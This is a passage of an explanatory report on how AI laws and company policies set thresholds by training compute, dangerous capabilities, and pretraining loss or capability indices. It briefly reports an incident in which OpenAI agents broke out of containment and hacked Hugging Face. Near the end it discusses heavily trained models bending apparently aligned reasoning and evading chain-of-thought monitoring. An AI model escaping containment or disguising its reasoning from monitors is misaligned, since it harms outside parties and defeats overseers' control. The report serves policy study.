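Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for any of these numbers. EPA could at least say how many more children would lose lung function at 0.09 than at 0.08. Nobody has produced a similar comparison for 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, partly because the harms that worry legislators most haven't happened yet.

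California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a related objection in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. He questioned whether a law should depend on the cost and number of computations instead of a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the threshold by regulation. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, but an analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal of that power among the changes made to satisfy opponents. The final law requires only a yearly review, and legislators must make any change.

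### Where compute and capability part

A fixed threshold becomes more permissive as algorithms improve. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in October 2023 could then be matched with 3.7 × 10²⁴ by October 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold. The real rate is uncertain and probably differs between developers. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) notes that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. The biggest companies may therefore gain the most.

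Size also predicts capability less reliably than it once did. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers didn't find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

Distillation weakens the link further, because a developer can train a small model on a large one's outputs and reproduce much of its behavior with a fraction of the compute. The EU's guidelines partly address this by adding the original model's compute to the total, so a compressed version of a large model can still count as general-purpose (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). That works best when one company makes both models, since a developer that copies a competitor's model usually doesn't know how much compute went into it.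 New York's original law also covered distilled models and included a $100 million test based on the cost of compute. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language.

The EU treats changes to an existing model more leniently. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes its legal provider only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. This exempts thousands of small businesses from the law. But if a little fine-tuning can add a dangerous ability or remove a safeguard, the one-third rule won't cover the change.

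Models that reason at length before answering raise another difficulty, because much of their computation happens when people use them. A user who pays for more computation can get better results from the same model without any change in its training compute.

Lowering the threshold would not solve all of these problems. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and, in a projection cited by Maldonado, more than 200 by 2030. Many of those models will be unremarkable by then. A threshold that stays at 10²⁶ can therefore cover too many models and still miss some of the most capable ones. Lowering it to catch those would cover even more unremarkable models, and raising it would miss more capable ones.

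### Claude models below the line

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people overestimate how much compute the company uses. Most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and some took far less, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

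Outsiders can't check this claim because AI companies keep their training figures secret, but there are decent reasons to believe it. The disclosure helps competitors, and McCandlish used it to support a lower threshold that he expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers. It also fits an earlier note from Anthropic, published in March by Willison (2025), which put Claude Sonnet 3.7 below 10²⁶ and its training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars. However, the claim also makes Anthropic look more efficient than its competitors, which is a reason to doubt it.

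The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov thought that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. Nesov had earlier guessed that one of the Opus 4 models used 650 billion parameters per token and 120 training tokens for each of those parameters, for which the formula gives 3 × 10²⁶. After the disclosure he revised this to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives 7 × 10²⁵. The first guess is three times California's threshold and the second is below it. Compute is therefore easy to establish only for someone with access to the company's records.

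What the disclosure means in law depends partly on what each statute counts. SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The EU also includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, as PPC Land notes in *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, and SB 53 doesn't mention that. Here is an invented model, in units of 10²⁵ operations:

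| | Amount | Pretraining only | California's wording | EU's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 | – | – | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

This model would exceed even the American threshold of 10^26 operations under the EU's way of counting, but not under California's. Under California's method, a developer near the threshold could stay below it by moving work from reinforcement learning into synthetic data. California's inclusion of later training makes no difference for Claude, because McCandlish's figure already includes it. He didn't say whether the figure includes synthetic data.

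Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are probably not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic is probably still covered, because the law applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, at least one frontier model. It would have to publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers, but it wouldn't have to publish reports on new Claude models below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations or report incidents involving them. A competitor that trained equally capable models but never exceeded the threshold would have no duties under the law.

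The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ covers many more models. Anthropic expects that a threshold at that level would cover Claude models that the higher one does not.

McCandlish also blamed the 10²⁶ threshold for excluding an incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. California said the hack fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). But a lower compute threshold might not have made the hack reportable, because SB 53 mostly limits reportable incidents to those that cause death or injury or involve a catastrophic risk.

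### A trigger for scrutiny

Supporters of compute thresholds have long conceded that compute is a crude measure of danger. Heim and Koessler recommend it only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look. Tests of what a model can do would then determine which precautions its developer must take. The Commission likewise calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the best approach available for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

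Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) argues that without a filter such as a compute threshold, a regulator concerned about dangerous capabilities would have to require expensive tests of every new model. Many startups could not afford the tests, though large companies could, and most of the models tested would be ones that nobody had reason to fear. Other filters have worse defects. For example, the number of users is known only after release, when it may be too late.

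This argument is a good answer to the complaint that some large models are harmless, since the worst their developers face is an unnecessary evaluation. It is weaker for models below the threshold, because the law requires no evaluation that could correct the filter's mistake. The 2024 argument relied on the most capable language models consistently being the ones trained with the most compute. If several of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 fell below 10²⁶, a filter at that level no longer does what its supporters promised.

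The California Legislature had foreseen part of this in *California SB 53* (2025), which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. McCandlish, however, was describing frontier models from one of the largest companies.

A threshold that fails to cover a case does less harm if someone can still act on that case. Courts can strike down a map even if its district populations differ by less than 10%, as they did in Georgia, where Democrats had treated that figure as a safe harbor. Similarly, the European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations, although it would have to learn about the model without the notice it normally gets when a model crosses the threshold. Under the American definitions, a developer that stays below 10²⁶ operations does have a safe harbor.

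### Lower lines and other tests

Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations. A revenue test that already exempts startups weakens the usual objection that a low threshold burdens them. But if efficiency improves threefold each year, a tenfold cut offsets only about two years of improvement. According to 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, expects a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any one training run, even if it placed no limits on its own research.

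Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A threshold on a company's total compute would capture these uses better than one on a single training run. But it would also count the compute used to answer customers' questions, so a company with a popular but ordinary model might exceed it.

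The disclosure also worries people who want governments to enforce an international slowdown by monitoring large groups of chips. BackslashN called it really bad news for such plans. Nesov was less pessimistic, arguing that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations, and the hardware needed for that would be hard to hide.

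Maldonado would have Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would combine a capability requirement with several signs of a company's size, such as a valuation over $10 billion, more than 500 employees working on AI, and 10²⁶ operations of training compute or a different number set by a new commission. The commission would also define the capability threshold, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). Companies would find this test harder to avoid by training efficiently, but the commission would have to decide which capabilities meet the threshold, which is difficult.

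California's government has since suggested relying less on the compute threshold. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and release. Unless the standards were very light for small developers, they would revive the objection about startups that the threshold was supposed to avoid.

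Others would measure the model more directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Heim and Koessler also discuss effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the algorithm. They expect it to track risk better than a raw count, but it is much harder to measure because someone has to estimate the effect of each secret improvement. Tests of dangerous capabilities track risk better still, but a developer can't run them until it has trained at least part of the model, and by then the model may already be inside the company's systems.

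## Dangerous-capability thresholds and the tests that disagree about them

Tests of what a model can do come closer to measuring danger than training compute does, but somebody still has to decide which results indicate too much danger. AI companies have written most of the existing thresholds, in voluntary policies on when a model needs stronger safeguards. California, New York and the EU drew on these policies for their AI laws, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

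### From acceptable risk to dangerous ability

The companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a weapon. Older industries often use risk thresholds, which are defined by the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

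They consider risk thresholds more principled but think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base decisions on directly. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then maps the steps by which a model could lead to harm and works out what level of ability would push the risk over the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers check models against it.

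Suppose a government will accept an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. It believes that 200 people try each year and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI, which makes the yearly chance about 0.2%. A model that raised each person's chance by half would bring the yearly chance to 0.3%, so the capability threshold is a 1.5-fold improvement. If only 20 people try, the yearly chance starts at 0.02%, and a model could make each of them six times as likely to succeed before reaching the same limit.

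Nobody knows whether the right number is 20 or 200, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. They also warn that a strict risk limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. But the method separates the value judgment (0.1 points) from the factual guesses, so people can debate each on its own. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make the value judgment.

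Companies have started to quantify the severity of harm. A draft proposal to Congress from Anthropic would let the government block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A complete risk threshold would also need to specify the probability of the harm.

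### How the companies word their thresholds

The table paraphrases thresholds from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's 2025 framework, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| | Biological and chemical weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, probably because of AI |
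| OpenAI | "High": meaningfully helps novices create known threats | "High": like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer. "Critical": for example, progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with modest resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | AI progress becomes substantially faster than in the past |

Nearly all the numbers are in the right-hand column. The weapons thresholds use words such as "significantly" and "meaningfully", so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic has a second, higher weapons threshold for models that could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic compares the potential harm to that of COVID-19, but doesn't set a test score for this threshold either.

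The consequences of crossing a threshold have become less strict. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI. The May 2025 version still allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if the model was far from the thresholds or had the required safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay only in certain cases, such as when it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

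OpenAI made a similar change in 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, while Google DeepMind added one for harmful manipulation.

Some revisions came at convenient moments. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed its next security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, and eight days later the company applied that standard for the first time. It explained, reasonably, that the weapons threat it had in mind came more from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards than from the few employees who could steal a model. Other revisions made the policy stricter, such as the requirement since April 2026 that a trust overseeing the company approve its choice of outside reviewers. But a company that can rewrite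 its own threshold is in much the same position as Missouri's legislators, who got the limit on their maps loosened before anyone had used it.

### Biology: questions, experts and a laboratory

The easiest way to test a model's knowledge of biology is to ask it questions. Götting and colleagues reported in 2025 that expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. Companies also use expert red-teaming, in which specialists spend hours trying to get dangerous help from a model and then judge how useful it was. Red-teaming can reveal things that a fixed list of questions misses, but specialists notice bad advice that a novice would follow.

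A trial with novices directly measures how AI affects people's performance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no scientific instruction, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions turned off.

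Participants worked on five tasks that imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The study mainly measured how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
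| Growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

Four people with AI and five without it finished the core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner. It also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. On the DNA task, the models often recommended wrong sequences and materials.

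The P values in the table come from one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement and so reach significance more easily than the usual two-sided tests. The result for regular attenders is also one of several secondary comparisons, so it is suggestive at best.

So few people succeeded that the main result doesn't prove AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. So, after the fact, they combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean AI makes success less likely, to 2.62.

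### When a danger "cannot be ruled out"

The trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May 2025, a month before the trial began, with its stronger safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic added the safeguards because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, though it hadn't concluded that it had. In Anthropic's own trial, people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons, and those with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a model that can operate a web browser.

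These decisions seem inconsistent with the laboratory result because they addressed a different question. Since October 2024 Anthropic's policy had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold, so a lack of evidence counted against the model. Hong and colleagues asked whether the evidence showed that AI helped, so missing evidence favored the model. A court makes a similar choice when it decides whether a state must justify its map or challengers must prove it unfair.

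Even if Anthropic had had the laboratory results in advance, they might not have settled the matter. In the invented example, the threshold was a 1.5-fold improvement if 200 people try each year, and the trial's interval can't exclude that. If only 20 people try, the threshold was sixfold, and the trial would clear the models easily. (This assumes that doing better at laboratory tasks makes an attack equally more likely, which is doubtful. The trial provided the equipment and materials, and nobody had to combine the steps into one project.)

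Treating an unproven danger as real makes sense when the safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm. It also gives companies a reason to run better tests, since those might rule out the danger. However, a company that says it can't rule out a danger reveals little about how large it thinks the danger is, because it can say the same about a borderline model and one far past the threshold.

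A trial that takes eight weeks to run and six more months to publish also can't keep up with new models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as reaching the lower weapons threshold. The 2025 trial provides little evidence either way about a model released a year later, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case.

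No rule settles which test should prevail when a benchmark suggests expert ability but a trial finds little effect. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

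### Running out of hard tasks

Tests of whether AI can do AI research have become too easy for models, which is a different problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed a measure called the time horizon. METR's researchers time skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, have a model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve falls to 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

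METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, had a time horizon of 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half. To find it, testers need plenty of tasks that the model fails, but the test had few tasks of 16 hours or more, and Mythos Preview failed too few tasks overall. Time horizons used to double about every seven months, and at that rate the interval covers 19 months of progress. If a law had set a threshold at 24 hours, this result couldn't have established whether the model was above or below it.

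METR can add longer tasks, but it has to find people to spend days on each one, and a new set of tasks can change the measured trend. In early 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimates of progress rose. The post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

The companies' own tests also have little room left to measure improvement. A LessWrong post by wunan quotes an Anthropic system card as finding that all its AI research tests were close to saturation, with models scoring near the maximum. The same card reported that the staff who used AI most estimated a median twofold productivity gain.

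Such surveys are a poor replacement. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the survey was small and people find it hard to judge their own productivity gains. In a separate METR survey the same month, respondents thought AI had tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* finds a fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic very unlikely.

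Records of output are harder to exaggerate but also need interpretation. Anthropic reported merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding tools had more than doubled researchers' total output, though some colleagues disagreed.

### Has progress doubled?

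Anthropic's threshold is based on the pace of AI progress, not productivity. To meet it, AI capabilities must be improving twice as fast as they would without AI's help, and twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration. In the policy's example, the baseline is a year in which more compute and better algorithms together increase effective scale ninefold. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold increase.

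Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again on July 8. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI makes it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress would not indicate. This reasoning is defensible, but the revision narrowed the threshold one week before Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the company's models against it.

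In the public version of that report, from August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not.

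METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, on a broader study. Its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Anthropic did not pay METR for the work but let it use Anthropic's models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

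| METR's estimate of the acceleration | Factor |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, from Anthropic's version of a capability index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range under other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |

These figures come from the summaries in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

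A threshold of exactly two falls inside both ranges in the table. North Carolina's congressional map presented the same difficulty, because some experts calculated an efficiency gap below the limit and others calculated one above it. In that case, anyone could repeat the calculation with public election results.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included forecasts of future models' performance and, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the analysis of what might slow progress. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. That is better than publishing nothing, but readers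 have to trust METR's judgment of evidence that METR itself says has several plausible interpretations.

METR's staff disagreed about what the evidence showed. Mowshowitz quotes one staff member, Ajeya Cotra, as concluding from the study and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic then reached the same conclusion on different grounds. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found this conclusion in a document the company filed on November 10 for its planned stock market listing. Anthropic said there that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In an assessment dated November 9, it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that the company either observes or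 expects.

Counting expected acceleration is sensible, since benchmarks reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in the same filing that it had recognized a past acceleration only afterward. But a threshold based on forecasts is even harder for outsiders to check than one based on scores. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't identify the future models in the filing, or state how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

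Development can continue after a model meets the threshold, but Anthropic commits to ambitious security projects, closer monitoring of its own AI work, and an outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and leaves out important information. Reviewers may publish their disagreements, but Anthropic's executives decide whether the threshold has been met.

### Cybersecurity: simulated and real targets

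OpenAI's 2025 framework also sets thresholds for cyberattacks. A model can reach "Critical", the highest level, by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets with only a general goal from a person. Models at this level need safeguards during development as well as after release.

Testers can't let a model attack real companies, so they build simulated networks for it to break into. Suppose a model breaks into an outside tester's hardest network on every attempt, with the model's safeguards turned off and nobody defending the network.

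Testing with the safeguards off is appropriate, because a capability threshold concerns what a model can do without them. The absence of defenders is a better reason for caution, and a test on one simulated network can't establish how the model would fare against many different real ones. Such a result would support a Critical rating but wouldn't prove that the rating was correct.

To tell whether the next model was more dangerous, the tester would also need a harder test than any it had. If the tester disagreed with OpenAI about the rating, it could publish its findings, but under the framework OpenAI decides the rating.

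## Pretraining loss or a capability index: the dispute over how to pace AI development

In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested that AI companies pace their work partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and, unlike other tests, doesn't run out of hard tasks. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 with examples of models that have almost the same loss but very different abilities.

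### What pretraining loss measures

After pretraining, a model can assign a probability to every token that might come next in a text. To calculate its loss, researchers give it text that wasn't in its training data, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually followed, and average the results. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the researchers check what probability it gave to "chocolate".

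Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% to the correct tokens in a three-token text. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so loss and log-perplexity are the same number, and lower is better. Here the perplexity is 2.15, which means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

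Prediction is also a form of compression. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that a program can use a model's probabilities to store text, with one bit for a token that the model gave a probability of one half and two bits for a token that it gave a probability of one quarter. Text takes less space to store when the model predicts it better.

### OpenAI's figures and the proposed limits

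Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI consists mostly of training better compressors, and that other techniques harness the resulting intelligence. He published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from the company's codebase. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists the loss levels that Pachocki linked to particular abilities. The middle column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave the correct token.

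| Loss | Typical probability | What Pachocki linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative ability in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solving one long-open mathematical problem after another |
| 0.68–0.70 (forecast) | 50–51% | New abilities that nobody yet knows how to test |

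*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached "a certain concrete milestone", such as a new generation of tools for monitoring a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). They could then move on to the next limit.

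*An Alien Mind*, an essay Pachocki published in September 2026, helps explain the choice of loss. OpenAI checks its models' behavior mainly by reading their chains of thought, but he wrote that better pretraining was making models much smarter even when they wrote out no reasoning. A limit on pretraining would therefore restrain the kind of progress that this method is least able to track. Loss also has an advantage over the compute thresholds in current laws, because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient algorithm, even if the number of operations stays the same.

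He conceded that pretraining loss has four weaknesses. Companies can't easily compare their numbers, loss doesn't correspond to any particular task, it leaves out improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Loss has a floor above zero because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model. A drop from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the remaining error if the floor is 0.60, but only a seventh if it is 0.20. Near the floor, a tiny change in loss could accompany a large jump in ability.

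This makes it hard to choose the first number. OpenAI's chart links past losses to abilities, but researchers added the abilities to the chart after seeing them. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator could justify stopping at 0.70 by arguing that some new ability will probably appear by then, but couldn't say what the limit would prevent.

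### How an index combines tests

Kaplan compared loss with a capability index, a single score that merges the results of many benchmarks. Averaging the results wouldn't work, because developers test their models on different benchmarks, and a score of 70% is more impressive on a hard one. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, as the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain. In a simplified form:

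Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A model one unit more able should score 73%, and a model two units more able should score 88%. If model A scores 73% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one, the easy test must be one unit below A's ability and the hard test one unit above it. If model B skips the easy test and scores 50% on the hard one, B is one unit more able than A and should score 88% on the easy test. With hundreds of models and benchmarks, a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores.

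The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Anthropic's own version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. According to the same notes' page on Epoch AI, most of the models come from Epoch's public data but most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic, and the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

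### Kaplan's counterexamples

Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table shows his figures, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with Epoch AI's public scores for comparison.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
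|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

(Claude 3.6 Sonnet is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Claude losses come from Anthropic's own measurements and the others from OpenAI's.)

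GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3's lead on the index equals about ten months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Anthropic has an interest in the index it built. Epoch's scores are within about two points of Anthropic's for every model here, but the two indices share some of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

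OpenAI's chart supports Kaplan on this point. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher on Epoch's index. Some of this gain came from letting models compute for longer before answering, which neither pretraining loss nor training compute measures.

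The second drawback is that developers can change the figure through their choice of training data or evaluation format. The third is that a limit on pretraining would give them a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Pachocki himself described in *An Alien Mind* how a model trained hard enough to achieve very difficult objectives can learn to bend its apparently aligned reasoning to suit the goal. So better pretraining makes models harder to monitor, and heavy reinforcement learning may give them worse motives. Whether to limit pretraining or reinforcement learning first depends on how well monitoring still works, which a benchmark score can't determine.

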